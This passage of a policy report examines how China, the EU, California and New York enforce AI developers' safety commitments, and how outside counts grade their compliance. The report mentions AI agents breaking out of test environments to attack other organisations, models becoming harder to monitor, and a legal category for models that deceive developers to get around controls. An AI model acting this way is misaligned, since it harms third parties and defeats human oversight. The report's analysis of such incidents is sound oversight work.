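Even if CAICT named a company that had broken its safety commitments, an authority would need the power to act on the finding. Depending on the country, the company might face a fine, an order to withdraw its model or only bad publicity. The authority would also need to learn of a severe risk in time to act.

### No penalty in the Chinese texts

None of the Chinese commitments, from the AIIA's 2019 draft pledge to CnAISDA's 2025 framework, provides for a fine, a suspension or expulsion from the alliance.

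The alliance could still punish a member informally, for example by keeping it out of working groups or testing rounds, but there is no public case of it doing so over a broken safety commitment. A signatory that skips its promised red-teaming faces legal trouble only if it also breaks a law.

### The CAC's filing process

The CAC's filing process is the main control on public release in China. It is based on the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures also let the authorities order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

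TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what a company had to do before filing. The national standards that took effect in November 2025 cover the same ground. Under the 2024 text, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The company checks each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. It rejects any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
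2. It filters the remaining data and writes rules for the people who label it, covering all 31 risks that the standard lists.
3. It tests the model's answers, including whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse. One measure is the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks.
4. It submits an assessment report with its filing.

The standard classifies 29 of the 31 risks as types of illegal or unhealthy information. It addresses severe risks in one sentence of its general provisions, which tells companies to be cautious about AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and biological or chemical weapons. That sentence sets no test or limit. A developer could do everything the standard specifies without learning whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen.

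The filing requirement is still strong, because a company that builds a public service on another developer's model must choose one that has completed filing. A developer that fails therefore loses business customers as well as its own users. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Zhipu and MiniMax all helped draft the standard, so they had a say in the test their own products would face. CAICT, which wrote the voluntary commitments, is not a named drafter, so it had no formal part in writing the test that can block a launch.

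Filing also applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a dangerous model or use it internally without filing. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council suspend dangerous AI development. This would close that gap by allowing the government to stop work on a model before release, when the developer can still keep it from spreading.

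The proposal is not law and may not become law soon. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese academics still debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policy, and that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules. The legislature did revise the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a new article commits the government to stronger monitoring, evaluation and oversight of AI risks, alongside support for research, data and computing power. The article does not specify when a developer must stop.

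### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mostly through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access that may extend to source code. Finally, the Commission can ask the company to make changes.

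The Commission's most drastic step under the last power is to ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of that part of the act, is "request", but a company that refuses can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading information or denies the office access to a model.

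If a company under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk (the act's term for the gravest dangers from general-purpose models), the act also lets the Commission make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct. The company cannot withdraw such a promise, as it could a Seoul commitment.

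So far the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

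By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already disputed this in October. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers, like China's filing process, cover a dangerous model only when the company offers it to others.

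Staffing also limits the office. In July it had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October. It would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This timetable is better suited to careful investigations of past conduct than to urgent decisions about upcoming launches.

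In an open letter that Uuk reports, several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also pointed out that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including evaluation results. Even a large fine deters little if the office cannot find out that a company has broken a promise.

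### How California and New York make a promise binding

California and New York require each large developer to write its own safety rules and then hold the developer to them, instead of writing detailed rules themselves. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, says that such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors.

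A voluntary promise becomes enforceable in three steps:

1. The company publishes a framework that says, for example, that it will not release a model above a certain threshold without extra safeguards.
2. The law obliges the company to comply with its published framework.
3. If the company releases the model without the safeguards, it has broken the law as well as its promise, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

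The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same language, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws differ mainly in deadlines and penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
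|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
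| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California and New York both lowered the penalties before finalizing their laws. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. New York's penalties were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

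The duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01 percent, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations* also mentions the risk of losing customers' goodwill. But a company that expects to earn hundreds of millions from an early release would not delay it just to avoid the fine. The law probably works more by creating an official record that a named company broke its word, which customers, investors and courts can then use.

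The reporting duties are also narrow. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already caused harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A bad test result before launch is not an incident, so it triggers neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour reporting deadline.

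### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitment

A company bound by its own framework can change it. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year because testing methods and models change quickly. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's permission, and the law sets no minimum standard for the new version.

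Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to do this regardless of what competitors did. In it, Anthropic separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular public reports on risk.

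Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A broader objection is that Anthropic gave up its promise to stop when stopping was expensive, which is mainly when such a promise is useful.

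The company's reasoning is at least consistent with what its chief executive did later. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Dario Amodei published an essay in September calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Someone who thinks a pause works only if everybody joins could reasonably drop a promise made alone and campaign for a joint one. But a joint pause needs somebody to enforce it, and until then the essay doesn't replace the commitment the public has lost.

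The episode also shows the limit of enforcing promises that a company can rewrite. California could hold Anthropic to whichever version of its framework was in force, but not to the version that the public had relied on. A legislature could narrow this gap while still letting companies revise their frameworks, for instance by applying a weaker threshold only to models whose testing starts after the company has published the change.

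### Two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer has said it will not release a model that gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon, unless safeguards bring the risk down. Two weeks before launch, an outside tester gets such help from the model with all its safeguards switched on. The managers want to keep to the launch date.

| System | Who learns of the finding before launch? | Who may publish it? | Who can stop the launch? |
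|---|---|---|---|
| China | The company, and CAICT if it ran the test | The company, or CAICT if it chooses to | The company, or the CAC if it hears of the finding and decides to act |
| European Union | The company, and the AI Office if somebody reports it | Mainly the company | The company, or the Commission by a request that a fine can back |
| California and New York | The company | The company, which must publish a summary of its risk assessment by launch | The company; the attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards |
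| US federal testing | The company, and the government if its institute ran the test | Depends on the agreement | The company |

**In China**, the AIIA's commitments would not require the company to delay. If CAICT ran the test, they would not oblige it to tell the CAC. The CAC could almost certainly stop the launch, either through the filing process or with a telephone call. But the company's assessment report only has to cover the 31 listed risks, so the CAC could approve the model without learning about the pathogen.

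**In the EU**, a company that has signed the Code of Practice has promised to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and to report to the AI Office on the model's risks, normally by the time of launch. The tester could warn the office sooner through the whistleblower tool that Mätzler mentions. The Commission could then ask the company to hold the model back, but two weeks is very little time. In December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to questions it had sent in October. It would more likely act after the launch, which would be too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

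**In California**, releasing the model would break the company's framework and therefore the law. By the time of launch, the company must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outsiders' role in them. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but hiding the finding could count as making a misleading statement. The public might learn of the danger on launch day. No state official has to approve the launch first. New York's law will work in much the same way from January 2027.

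California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but according to the legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. An outside tester who went to the attorney general might therefore lose the client, and perhaps face a claim for breach of contract, without the legal protection from retaliation that an employee would have.

The company could also rewrite its threshold. If it did so on the day of the finding and launched two weeks later, it would still have 16 days after the launch to publish the new version and its reasons. A court might decide that an unpublished change cannot excuse a breach of the published framework, but the law is unclear on this. From 2028, the annual audit in Illinois could uncover what happened, possibly months after the launch.

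**The US government** might know about the danger before any state. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that every major American developer now gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards reduced so that testers can look for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft joined a programme that already covered OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests* for Reuters. The center had completed more than 40 assessments. But these arrangements are voluntary, and the company still decides whether to launch.

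In all four rows, only the company is certain to know about the finding and have the power to act on it before launch. China's government has the most power to intervene, but no rule requires companies to give it this kind of information. California's law requires companies to disclose the information but gives the state little power to stop the launch.

### Responsible Care

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and two American programmes suggest how much the threat of a penalty matters. The first is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, safety and emergency planning. Like the AIIA's commitments, the programme at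 first relied on companies' own accounts of their progress and had no explicit sanction for those that fell behind.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public records of toxic releases to compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences such as size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and some analyses suggest they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join.

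King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join for the reputation and leave the work to others. The study was observational, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the records did not capture. The codes also covered more than toxic releases, and members may have done better at preventing accidents. Still, the programme had a strong common motive, detailed codes and a powerful association behind it, and it produced no visible improvement in the outcome that outsiders could measure. The AIIA's commitments are vaguer, and no public register records how dangerous each company's models are.

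### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the more encouraging example. American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, regularly visit and grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

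Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and credited it with real improvements in safety. The title refers to the risk that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, which gave each company a strong interest in how the others behaved.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the company's management and its recovery plan, and the top executives left. INPO's criticism carried far more weight once the company needed a regulator's permission to restart the reactors.

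AI developers lack some of the conditions that helped INPO. Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing their problems to one another. Alibaba and Tencent, or OpenAI and Anthropic, compete for the same customers and have secrets their rivals could use. Nuclear inspectors also had decades of engineering practice to draw on, while AI testers still disagree about basic methods.

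The regulator's power also covered the danger that INPO's inspectors were looking for. In China, CAICT might find that a model helps people write malware or make a weapon, but the CAC's filing standard mostly concerns what the model says. Singling out companies in public is one remedy, but INPO managed without it. Even if CAICT published its results on severe risks anonymously, it could give them to the CAC with the companies named before each filing. The CAC would then need a rule that lets it refuse a filing because of those results.

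## What outside counts show about compliance

There is no public register for AI like the one King and Lenox used for chemical plants, so researchers checking whether AI developers keep their safety commitments must rely mostly on what the developers publish. Several groups have counted or graded this material.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
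|---|---|---|
| Signature | The company accepted a text | It may have changed nothing |
| Company's own disclosure | The company has described a practice | The description may be vague or untrue |
| Published test result | Somebody tested a particular model and reported a finding | The company may have picked an easy test or left out a bad result |
| Outside check | Somebody else confirmed or corrected the company's claim | The company may have limited what the reviewer saw or published |
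| Changed decision | A finding altered a release, a safeguard or a training run | The company may have had other reasons for the change |

The order reflects how much it would cost a company to produce the evidence without doing any safety work. Signing is free, while delaying a release loses revenue. The order is only rough, because a company's unsupported account of a delay is weaker evidence than a thorough outside check.

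Who controls publication also matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms on which outsiders have tested companies' models before release. OpenAI had the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report went into its system card, the document on a model's abilities and safety that a developer publishes with it. Under another arrangement, the company wrote its own summary of the findings and showed it to the evaluator to confirm the facts. Readers of such documents learn about an outside test only through the company, so the evidence is closer to a company disclosure than to an outside check.

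### The record of the Seoul signatories

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. None came from the three Chinese signatories.

The Chinese record had not visibly improved by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework. MiniMax and 01.AI do not appear to have published one either. Alibaba and DeepSeek have none, but they never signed the Seoul commitments and so have not broken them. The institute also urged the French signatory Mistral to publish a full framework, so the failing is not only Chinese.

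Some of the recent progress may be due to legislation. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. All five had also signed the Seoul commitments, so it is hard to tell how much the legislation and the commitments each contributed.

Companies have done worse on the promise to hold back a dangerous model. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions. A company could argue that it still keeps risk below its own threshold and has not had to decide whether to pause, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop or deploy such a model "at all".

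Nobody has the authority to settle arguments about compliance. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, Time magazine reported. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published its model card, a short safety document, about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

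### Grading the frameworks

A signatory could have met the Paris deadline with a poor framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the contents of twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the reasoning for each score and the passages they relied on, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact mistake.

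Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
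| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the most useful result because it shows that a typical company could triple its score by adopting what its competitors have already promised. This answers the objection that SaferAI expects too much of a young industry. The largest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated risk executive.

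Even the highest scores for analysing risk were low. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A compliance reviewer would find it hard to fail a company on such wording. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet listed by anyone.

These scores rate written frameworks, and a company's actual practices, such as how carefully it tests its models, may be better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that they looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was.

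SaferAI also has a stake in the criteria, which adapt a risk-management scheme by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the study that applies them. A low score therefore partly reflects a company's disagreement with SaferAI about what good risk management looks like. The peer ceiling has the same problem because it uses the same criteria.

### The White House commitments

Companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House can be used to check their conduct as well as their documents. Companies began making these eight commitments in July 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. By summer 2024, sixteen companies had signed, none of them Chinese.

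*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest by far for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

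A zero for security is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what they could see, and a company that protects its weights well has some reason not to reveal how, since the details could help thieves. But a company can say that an outside firm has tested its security without revealing those details, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify disclosing nothing. The paper recommends that companies volunteer proof that they have kept their promises. Two of its authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on an index that grades AI developers on transparency.

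The study shows that outsiders can score a promise even if it has no thresholds or penalties. The AIIA's commitments are about as general as the White House ones. A researcher who reads Chinese could write a similar rubric for all 22 signatories, although CAICT's entries are brief and would leave many items blank.

### Results for 857 Chinese releases

The largest count of Chinese developers' safety results is by SemiAnalysis, an American firm that researches the chip and AI industries. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each model, it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that model specifically.

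It found one for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. A fuller account by a Russian news site, SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), adds how many results came after launch. Together the two accounts give this breakdown:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
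|---|---|---|
| A matching result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A matching result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No matching result, but not counted as lacking any disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The two accounts do not explain the 13 releases in the fourth row. For those releases, companies may have described safety work without giving a result, or given a result for a whole model family.

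When results came after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. A late result can still help a business choose a model, but it is much less useful when an open model has a dangerous ability, because the developer cannot recall the model.

SemiAnalysis counted results on a wide range of subjects, including privacy, harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks. A count of results on severe risks alone would therefore be even lower than the headline figure. SecurityLab reports that only four of the nine launch documents described behavioural safety, and only three included checks of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of such abilities with GLM-5.3, a 2026 model.

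Both news accounts warn that companies may have tested their models without publishing the results. In many cases they almost certainly did, because the CAC's filing process requires companies to test a model's answers but not to publish the results. It is much less certain that anyone tested whether the 813 releases would help with weapons.

SemiAnalysis has interests of its own. It sells research to customers who follow the competition between American and Chinese technology, and it used the count to argue that Chinese safety policy restrains services already in use more than the development of new models. Neither news account mentions a count of American releases by the same method. Without that comparison, the 3.6 percent figure shows that Chinese developers publish little, but not how far they trail American ones.

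### How 82 percent and 3.6 percent can both be right

CAICT reported that 18 of the AIIA's 22 signatories, or 82 percent, had disclosed how they carried out their commitments. At least six of SemiAnalysis's nine developers are among those signatories: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. The two figures appear to conflict because they count different things.

| | CAICT | SemiAnalysis |
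|---|---|---|
| Unit | A company | A model release |
| What counts | A description of any safety practice | A safety result for a specific model |
| Who is covered | 22 signatories, including phone makers, telecoms companies and security firms | Nine leading AI developers |
| Period | Practices collected from March 2025 and counted by January 2026 | Releases from 2021 to September 2026 |

The two figures differ mostly because CAICT counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts model releases. The nine developers averaged 95 releases each, so the count must include many small models and variants as well as flagships. If a developer described its red-teaming once on CAICT's website and published safety results for three of its 95 models, CAICT would count the company as having disclosed, while SemiAnalysis would find results for about 3 percent of its releases. Even if all 43 practices on CAICT's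 website had been test results for different models, they would have covered only 5 percent of the 857 releases.

Counting every release equally also gives a small model that runs on a phone the same weight as a developer's most capable one. If the 31 results covered the most powerful models, the public would know more than the 3.6 percent figure suggests. But SecurityLab reports that 93 percent of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no published result. That is some reason to doubt that the 31 results covered the most powerful models, since reasoning models include many of the developers' strongest.

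SemiAnalysis's count starts almost four years before December 2024, the earliest that any company could have broken the AIIA's commitments. A separate figure for releases since December 2024 would be the fairest measure, but neither news account gives one. The reasoning models are a reasonable substitute, because Chinese developers released almost all of them from late 2024 onwards. The share with no result was only slightly lower among these models than in the full set, where it was about 95 percent.

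The missing share is probably well below 20 percent. Even if all 31 results belonged to models released after December 2024, the share could reach 20 percent only if the nine developers had released no more than 155 models in those 21 months. That is fewer than one a month for each company, which is hard to believe of developers that publish each new model in several sizes.

Neither percentage measures compliance. The AIIA's signatories promised to red-team their models and disclose their safety measures, but not to publish the results. A signatory could therefore have kept every commitment and still have all its releases among the 813. Since nobody has checked the disclosures, a signatory that skipped the red-teaming could also be among CAICT's 18. SemiAnalysis's figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular model, while CAICT's mainly shows that most signatories will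 answer a request from the alliance.

### Chinese and Western developers on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a more direct comparison because it grades six Western and three Chinese companies by the same method. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents, benchmark scores and survey answers, and seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

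| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
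| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, but the scores separate the leading three companies from the rest more clearly than they separate China from the West. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than xAI and Mistral, both of which signed in Seoul and could draw on the same published examples as Anthropic.

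The three Chinese companies do worst in the areas where graders depend on the developer's own account. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers their tests for dangerous abilities and their use of outside testers. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms. That domain draws partly on benchmarks that outsiders run, such as Stanford's HELM, so a developer can earn marks there without publishing anything.

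This fits two explanations equally well. Chinese developers may do some safety work they never publish, or they may work hard on everyday harms, which Chinese rules cover, and neglect severe ones. A CAICT report on which dangerous-capability tests each signatory ran, even without the results, would help distinguish the two.

The grades have other weaknesses:

- The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only their average, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.
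- Answering the institute's survey earns credit. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.
- The institute says that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect the country's regulation and not the companies' own leadership in safety. Part of a Chinese company's grade therefore belongs to the CAC.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders, including Stuart Russell, share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. A developer that is careful about safety but opposes a ban on superintelligence would lose marks. The panel includes Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute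 in Beijing, so not all the graders judged Chinese companies from abroad.

The index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the index does not independently confirm SaferAI's study either. An error in the shared approach would affect both. Anthropic comes first in both, but this may partly be because both sets of graders looked for the same things.

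Another count suggests that developers in both countries often publish little about safety, at least for agents. The AI Agent Index covers thirty state-of-the-art agents, built mainly in the United States and China. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four (13 percent) had published a system card specific to the agent. This figure is not comparable with SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent, because a system card is a document, not a single result, and a developer may have tested the underlying model thoroughly. But an agent can do harm that its model alone could not, for instance by using a customer's passwords.

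### Checks that do not depend on disclosure

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing publications by testing the models themselves, as Concordia AI does on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

Stelling and colleagues found much the same gap in companies' documents. In the frameworks they read, measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research that a company hoped to do. The evidence from tests and the evidence from documents agree, which makes the finding more credible than either would alone. Concordia AI wants governments and companies to take frontier risks more seriously, and it has worked with the AIIA and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it has an interest in the results.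 But it is less likely than a foreign critic to look for faults in Chinese models in particular.

Monitoring of this kind measures how safe models are, not whether companies kept a promise. Misuse safeguards might have improved because of the commitments, requests from regulators or complaints from customers. To credit the commitments, researchers would have to show that signatories improved more than similar companies that had not signed. This is difficult because most of the well-known Chinese developers signed the AIIA's commitments at the start.

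The Chinese state also inspects companies directly. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes local police inspections of registered AI models and services during 2026. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported in December that more than 60 percent of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had failed to follow the country's cybersecurity protection scheme.

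These inspections are much stronger evidence than the entries on CAICT's website. They show that registered companies often break binding rules, which makes it harder to assume that the same industry keeps its voluntary promises. But the bureau did not name the companies or say how many it inspected to arrive at the 60 percent figure. The police may also have started with companies they already suspected, and the rules they enforced have little to do with severe risks.

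CAICT's test of coding models left outsiders with a similar problem because most of its results are anonymous. In both cases, a Chinese public body found serious faults and reported them, but in a form that prevents anyone from holding a particular company responsible.

### Evidence that is still missing

No arrangement has produced strong evidence that developers keep their promises about severe risks. The best evidence so far differs a good deal from one arrangement to another.

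| Arrangement | Strongest evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AIIA and CAICT | Tests of 15 coding models from three named companies | No check of signatories' disclosures |
| Seoul commitments | Published frameworks from 12 of 20 signatories | Nobody rules on alleged breaches |
| Formal standards bodies | Certificates for how a company manages AI | Nothing on severe risks from a particular model |
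| Outside auditors | METR's published correction of a claim by Anthropic | No review of compliance with a whole framework |
| Government testing institutes | Results for named models | No finding on whether a developer kept its promises |

Evidence of changed decisions is the hardest to find. The clearest recent case is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to it in 2026, giving up potential sales. But the company ran and interpreted the decisive tests and chose the restriction itself. The case shows that a developer can hold back a dangerous model, but not whether it would do so if an outsider found the danger and the developer disagreed.

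According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a successor model, Fable 5, within days of its public release in June. The department acted under export controls on national security grounds, not because of a finding that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment. So the bodies that write or check such commitments played no part in the most forceful intervention against a frontier model in 2026.

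China has one possible case. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reported in August that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release can give a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model, but companies also stage releases to manage demand, so the staging alone proves little. It would count as a changed decision if Z.ai showed that a safety test had led it to drop a plan to release the model all at once.

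None of these cases has a public record showing that an independent reviewer's finding about a severe risk before release led to a delay or new safeguards. Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 came close, but that advice may not have prompted Anthropic's fix.

Nobody has produced a true compliance rate, meaning the share of promised tests that a developer actually ran. To calculate one, researchers would need a full list of the developer's releases and updates, and dated records of the tests on each. SemiAnalysis has shown that outsiders can compile much of the list, but the companies hold the test records.
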